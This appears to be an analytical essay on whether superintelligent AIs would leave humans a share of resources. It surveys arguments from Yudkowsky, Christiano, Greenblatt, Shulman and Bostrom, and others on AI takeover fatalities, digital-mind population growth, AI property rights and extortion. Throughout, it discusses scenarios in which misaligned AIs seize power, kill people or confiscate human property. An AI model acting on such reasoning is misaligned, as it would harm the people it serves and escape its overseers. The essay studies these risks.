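Humans and greater minds could both do well in the same universe, but only if whoever controls the resources is willing to leave humans a share. That willingness has to last, or the share has to be impossible to take back, for as long as there are humans who need it.

### The billionaire's $77

In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion. If Arnault gave away the same fraction of his fortune as Earth receives of the Sun's light, he would give away $77.18. He wouldn't miss $77, but he won't send it to you just because you ask. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose a little energy if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that it would have no reason to accept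 even this small loss unless it cared about something on Earth.

Yudkowsky is answering only the claim that superintelligences will leave us alone because the solar system is so large. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but he would do it because he wanted the cookie, and his wealth would explain very little of that choice. If someone knew how to build an AI that wanted to keep humans alive, Yudkowsky adds, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because our bodies run on a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Random generosity wouldn't save us either, because Arnault could give away $77 only about two billion times, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend it on.

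The economic case for trade doesn't guarantee that humans could buy their sunlight instead. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 buns, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Trade therefore saves Freedonia one hour, but if taking Sylvania's land would save it two, Freedonia does better by taking the land. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with horses, which could be sent to the glue factory once cars arrived because their work was no longer always worth the hay they ate.

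Some superintelligences might be content with a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky thinks this wouldn't help, because a company whose AI settled for so little would consider it a failure and build another. If even one superintelligence set out to capture all the Sun's light and nobody stopped it, Earth would go dark.

### A very slight concern

Paul Christiano uses the same tiny fraction to argue for a more hopeful conclusion. He estimates that an AI would gain at most a billionth more resources by killing humans, so even a very weak preference about whether they live or die would decide the matter. Human survival then depends mainly on whether AIs will have such a preference, and in which direction.

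Christiano thinks AIs will quite likely have a weak preference for keeping us alive. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and people would spend far more than that on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He estimates that we would collectively devote more than a millionth of our resources to giving weaker creatures what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we have observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind. AIs also learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for at least appearing kind.

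Soares replied that there are many ways to care about a weaker creature, and that most of them would not leave us alive and well. For instance, an AI might grant people's wishes exactly as stated, and only the most careful people would survive the results. He doubts that even humans have the kind of concern Christiano describes. He guesses that if we met a young alien civilization, we would try to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted.

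A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a harsher example, a planet of conscious beings whose highest hope is to build a machine that turns them and their children into paperclips. Out of concern for these beings, many humans would want to stop them by force. The beings would object as strongly as we would if somebody interfered with us.

If sparing us takes almost no resources, so does any other small project an AI might have for the Earth, such as restoring its ecosystems or replacing us with a better-behaved humanity. Christiano's argument therefore requires the AI's weak preference to be for the people who exist, living in a way they would accept.

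### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AIs with goals their developers never intended had already taken power. He gives about a 25% chance of human extinction and expects about half of all people to die on average. Half of those expected deaths come from extinction, and the other half from futures in which humanity survives but, on average, about 35% of people die.

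He starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs are racing one another. This gives about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. He also allows a 30% chance that the AIs have a much stronger motive and would devote over a thousandth of their resources to it, and some chance that they don't want rapid industrial growth at all. After these adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25%. Most of the remaining deaths come from the seizure of power itself. A slight concern for humans would do little to prevent these deaths, because the AIs would have much more at stake than a billionth of their resources.

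AIs might spare us out of kindness, or because someone else, such as aliens they meet later, offers them something in return. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a bargain. In later comments, he gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about us for our own sake to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping us alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would motivate them to spare us, provided that they take acausal trade seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

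If those two chances were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84%, close to Greenblatt's original 85%. But he agrees that they are linked. If minds rarely care about weaker creatures, there will be fewer kind AIs and fewer buyers. He has since raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills over half of humanity to about 35%, and he puts the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

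Another commenter points out that some buyers would prefer a stored copy of humanity to living humans, and that a copy would suit more buyers because any of them could rebuild the humans later. An AI that kept humans only to sell them would have a reason to keep whichever version sold best. But Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that the humans considered as bad as death.

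These are guesses about the motives of AIs that nobody has built, and they depend heavily on whether an AI would set aside a fixed fraction of its wealth for us or put each galaxy to the use it liked best.

### An agreement that fails without being broken

Even if greater minds grant humans a share, it may not last. Shulman and Bostrom observe that an agreement can appeal to everyone beforehand and still let one side trample the other later. Before greater minds exist, humans control everything and can offer them nearly all of it. Once they exist, they may be far stronger and more numerous than humans, who may have nothing left to offer.

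An agreement can ruin humans even if everyone obeys it, as Shulman and Bostrom's case of a universal basic income shows. Suppose a government divides $80 trillion a year equally among eight billion humans and a million digital minds, so each gets about $10,000 at first. A human needs at least $1,000 a year to survive. A digital mind can live on about $8, a 120th as much, which is the ratio in their illustration of energy use. If the number of digital minds doubles every month, the equal share eventually falls below what a human needs.

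| Month | Digital minds | Yearly payment to each human or digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $9,999 |
| 13 | 8.2 billion | $4,941 |
| 16 | 66 billion | $1,088 |
| 17 | 131 billion | $575 |
| 23 | 8.4 trillion | $9.53 |
| 24 | 17 trillion | $4.77 |

By month 17, humans can no longer live on the payment. Digital minds can live on it until month 23, so they can keep multiplying for half a year after humans begin to starve. Because the number of digital minds doubles every month, a larger fund would only postpone this. With a hundred times as much money, humans would last less than seven months longer, and with a billion times as much, about two and a half years longer, assuming someone kept building the hardware.

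Digital minds become the majority in month 13, when humans still receive nearly $5,000 a year. In a democracy, the digital minds could then vote to change both the payments and property law.

The speed of digital minds creates another danger. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that wars, revolutions and confiscations might keep happening at their usual intervals, but measured in digital time. If a society of minds running 1,000 times faster than ours had one upheaval in each of its centuries, humans would face one about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year life. Even if human property had a 99% chance of surviving each upheaval, it would have about one chance in 3,100 of surviving all 800.

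### Limits on copying

A government could keep the basic income from collapsing by limiting how fast minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who creates a mind might have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. The law could also make people split their voting power with their copies, so that they couldn't win elections by copying themselves.

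The rules would have to be in force before the population boom, because a digital majority could repeal them. They would also be hard to enforce, since anyone with enough hardware could copy a mind in secret. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor privately owned computers. A digital mind could do the inspecting, report any crime it found, and then discard its memory of everything else.

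That might work on Earth, but not across the reachable universe. If a settlement a million light years away began copying minds without limit, the authorities on Earth would learn of it a million years later, and their response would take at least another million years to arrive.

Humans would be safer with a fixed share of their own than with a payment that shrinks as the population grows. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest giving each person at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe. By Ord's figures, that is about 100,000 times the Sun's output, and shares for eight billion people would total less than a hundred-thousandth of the whole. Bostrom and Shulman also see a weaker case for giving humanity as much as 10%. A share that large would give humans more resources to defend themselves, but others would be much more tempted to take it.

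### Would AIs respect human property?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues that AIs would have good reason to respect human property if they owned property themselves. He points out that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then fear being next, and people who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing. By the same reasoning, AIs that held land and shares would hesitate to rob humans, even if humans did no useful work and lived entirely off what they owned.

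In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Daniel Filan objects that Alaskans are much like other Americans, while humans who produced nothing would be very different from AIs that did all the work. He argues that the AIs could agree to take the property of those who contribute nothing and leave everyone else's alone. Assadi answers that today's best AI will one day be as obsolete as the humans, so an AI that expects to be surpassed should not want a rule that takes everything from those who are no longer useful.

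While AIs keep improving, fear of their successors gives them a good reason to respect a human share. If progress ends, the most capable AIs will have no successors to fear. Older AIs might still side with us, but our safety would then depend on whether they were strong enough to resist the most capable ones.

Assadi also accepts that his argument fails if a single AI becomes powerful enough not to need anyone else's cooperation, or if AIs coordinate so well that they can rob humans without losing trust in one another. His clearest historical example of a total confiscation that may have been profitable is the British colonization of Tasmania, where an industrial power suddenly met a small society that shared no laws with it. He therefore thinks human property is safest if many different AIs join the human economy gradually.

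Some other economic arguments require humans to keep producing something. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a selfish superintelligence that wants zinc and can either buy it from humans or steal it. If humans can flee to a rival superintelligence, stealing too much drives them away. If they are trapped, a patient superintelligence still takes only part of what they make, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more. Even a superintelligence with no long-term interest in humanity might pay in advance for zinc that humans would otherwise never mine. But these results assume that human miners are worth keeping. If machines could mine the zinc more cheaply, the superintelligence would gain more from our land than from our work.

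Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that if AIs could own property and make contracts, humans and AIs would gain more from many small trades than from fighting, though they don't consider such rights a complete solution. According to Assadi, their proposal assumes that AIs will still want to hire people. *Give AIs a stake in the future* adds that humans start with nearly all the computers, factories and money. AIs that accepted human law could lease what they needed and outcompete those that rejected it, if the law wasn't too restrictive. Humans would therefore have a strong bargaining position, but they would lose it once AIs had their own factories.

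*Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights, the numbers that encode a trained model, and of the computing power they need to exist. It argues that a superintelligence with these rights would remain loyal because, when there are many AIs, legal security keeps any one of them from trying to dominate the rest. This protects humans only if the AIs think their own rights depend on ours. Inalienable ownership could also make the copying problem worse, because every new copy would have a permanent claim to the hardware it ran on.

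### Who would enforce human rights?

Property depends on a government to protect it, and papers disagree about how much influence humans would have over that government. *How to Count AIs* (2026) accepts that AIs may come to control a large part of the economy, but expects humans to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, expects governments to lose interest in their citizens once most of their revenue comes from machines. It compares such governments to states that depend on oil revenue, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has made most citizens fairly comfortable, but those citizens have little say in who governs them. The comparison therefore suggests that humans could be well off and still depend on rulers who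 don't need them.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) holds that any proposal for AI rights worth considering would preserve humans' absolute right to have their states protect them from harm by AIs. This is a sensible legal condition, but it does little for people whose state no longer answers to them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that sufficiently capable AIs could seize all physical capital and set human incomes at any level they liked, possibly zero. The policies it then discusses all assume that this doesn't happen. It also says that human and AI economies might conflict over energy, land and minerals on a finite planet, unless the AI economy operates entirely in space. So resources beyond Earth might remove one reason for AIs to ignore human property, though not every reason.

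Human wealth might also survive through inertia. One commenter on *on owning galaxies* imagines AIs that keep following their developers' rules, such as serving users well and obeying the law. In that scenario, the officials and executives in charge would mostly be rich already, so they would have little reason to abolish money. Another commenter replies that new technology has often let a new elite overthrow the old one. The essay expresses doubt that a superintelligence would give the universe to the less capable species that built it when it could keep the universe for itself.

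### Minds made to agree

Humans would need less protection from greater minds if those minds wanted to protect them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority have good lives, support the agreement, and build the same commitment into the minds they design. Humans would then have defenders as capable as anyone likely to attack them.

But it may be wrong to design a mind so that it will consent. Parents teach their children to respect their elders, and a child can think about the lesson and reject it. Many people would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to guarantee that respect, because the child would never have had the chance to do that.

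Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies. First, parents can leave an embryo's genes alone, but programmers have to give an AI some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good consequences. Second, an engineered child might have deeper wishes that conflict with the engineered one, and grow up guilty or frustrated, but designers might be able to give a digital mind a concern for humans that fits easily with everything else it wants.

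Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent isn't always enough to justify how a mind is treated, because someone could engineer an unusually compliant mind, which might then copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Still, a mind that agrees to leave humans 0.01% of the universe gives up far less than one that agrees to a life of servitude.

A perfectionist has a further reason to hesitate, because working out what is worth valuing is plausibly an excellence, and a mind that could never reconsider the human share would lack part of it. But if the mind could reconsider, it might decide that humans should lose their share. The plan also depends on knowing how to give an AI a lasting concern for humans, which Yudkowsky says nobody can yet do.

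Two sides that don't trust each other might build what Bostrom and Shulman call a treaty bot, a machine that enforces their agreement. If they built it together, the less capable side might miss a flaw that the other had hidden. The less capable side could design it alone and let the other inspect it, but might not be able to make one that worked well enough. Humans would have both problems with far more capable minds, so their best chance would be to build the machine while the gap in ability was still small.

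### Threats

Even an agreement that both sides keep may not protect humans from extortion. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

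Humans would be easy to extort because most of what they care about would be on one planet, which is also why they are easy to satisfy. Under policy C they would own about two million galaxies. Someone who didn't care about Earth could threaten to destroy it unless humans gave up every galaxy except the one containing it. Humans would lose little that they valued by agreeing, and whoever made the threat would lose almost nothing by carrying it out. Greater minds that cared about humans would be vulnerable too, because a rival could extort them by threatening humans.

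MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. If bad things count for more than good ones, a few threats that someone carries out could also destroy much of the value of the future. A law against threats might help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would agree to one or that it would last. Anyone who expects to profit from threats has a reason to oppose it. Under ordinary majority rule, a majority can also ban something it doesn't much care about, even if a minority values it highly.

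Bostrom and Shulman hope that AI could help people make commitments that others can rely on, which might discourage threats. If humans could bind themselves never to pay, and everyone knew it, nobody would gain by threatening Earth. But if an extortionist had already bound itself to destroy Earth unless humans paid, Earth would be destroyed and neither side would gain anything.
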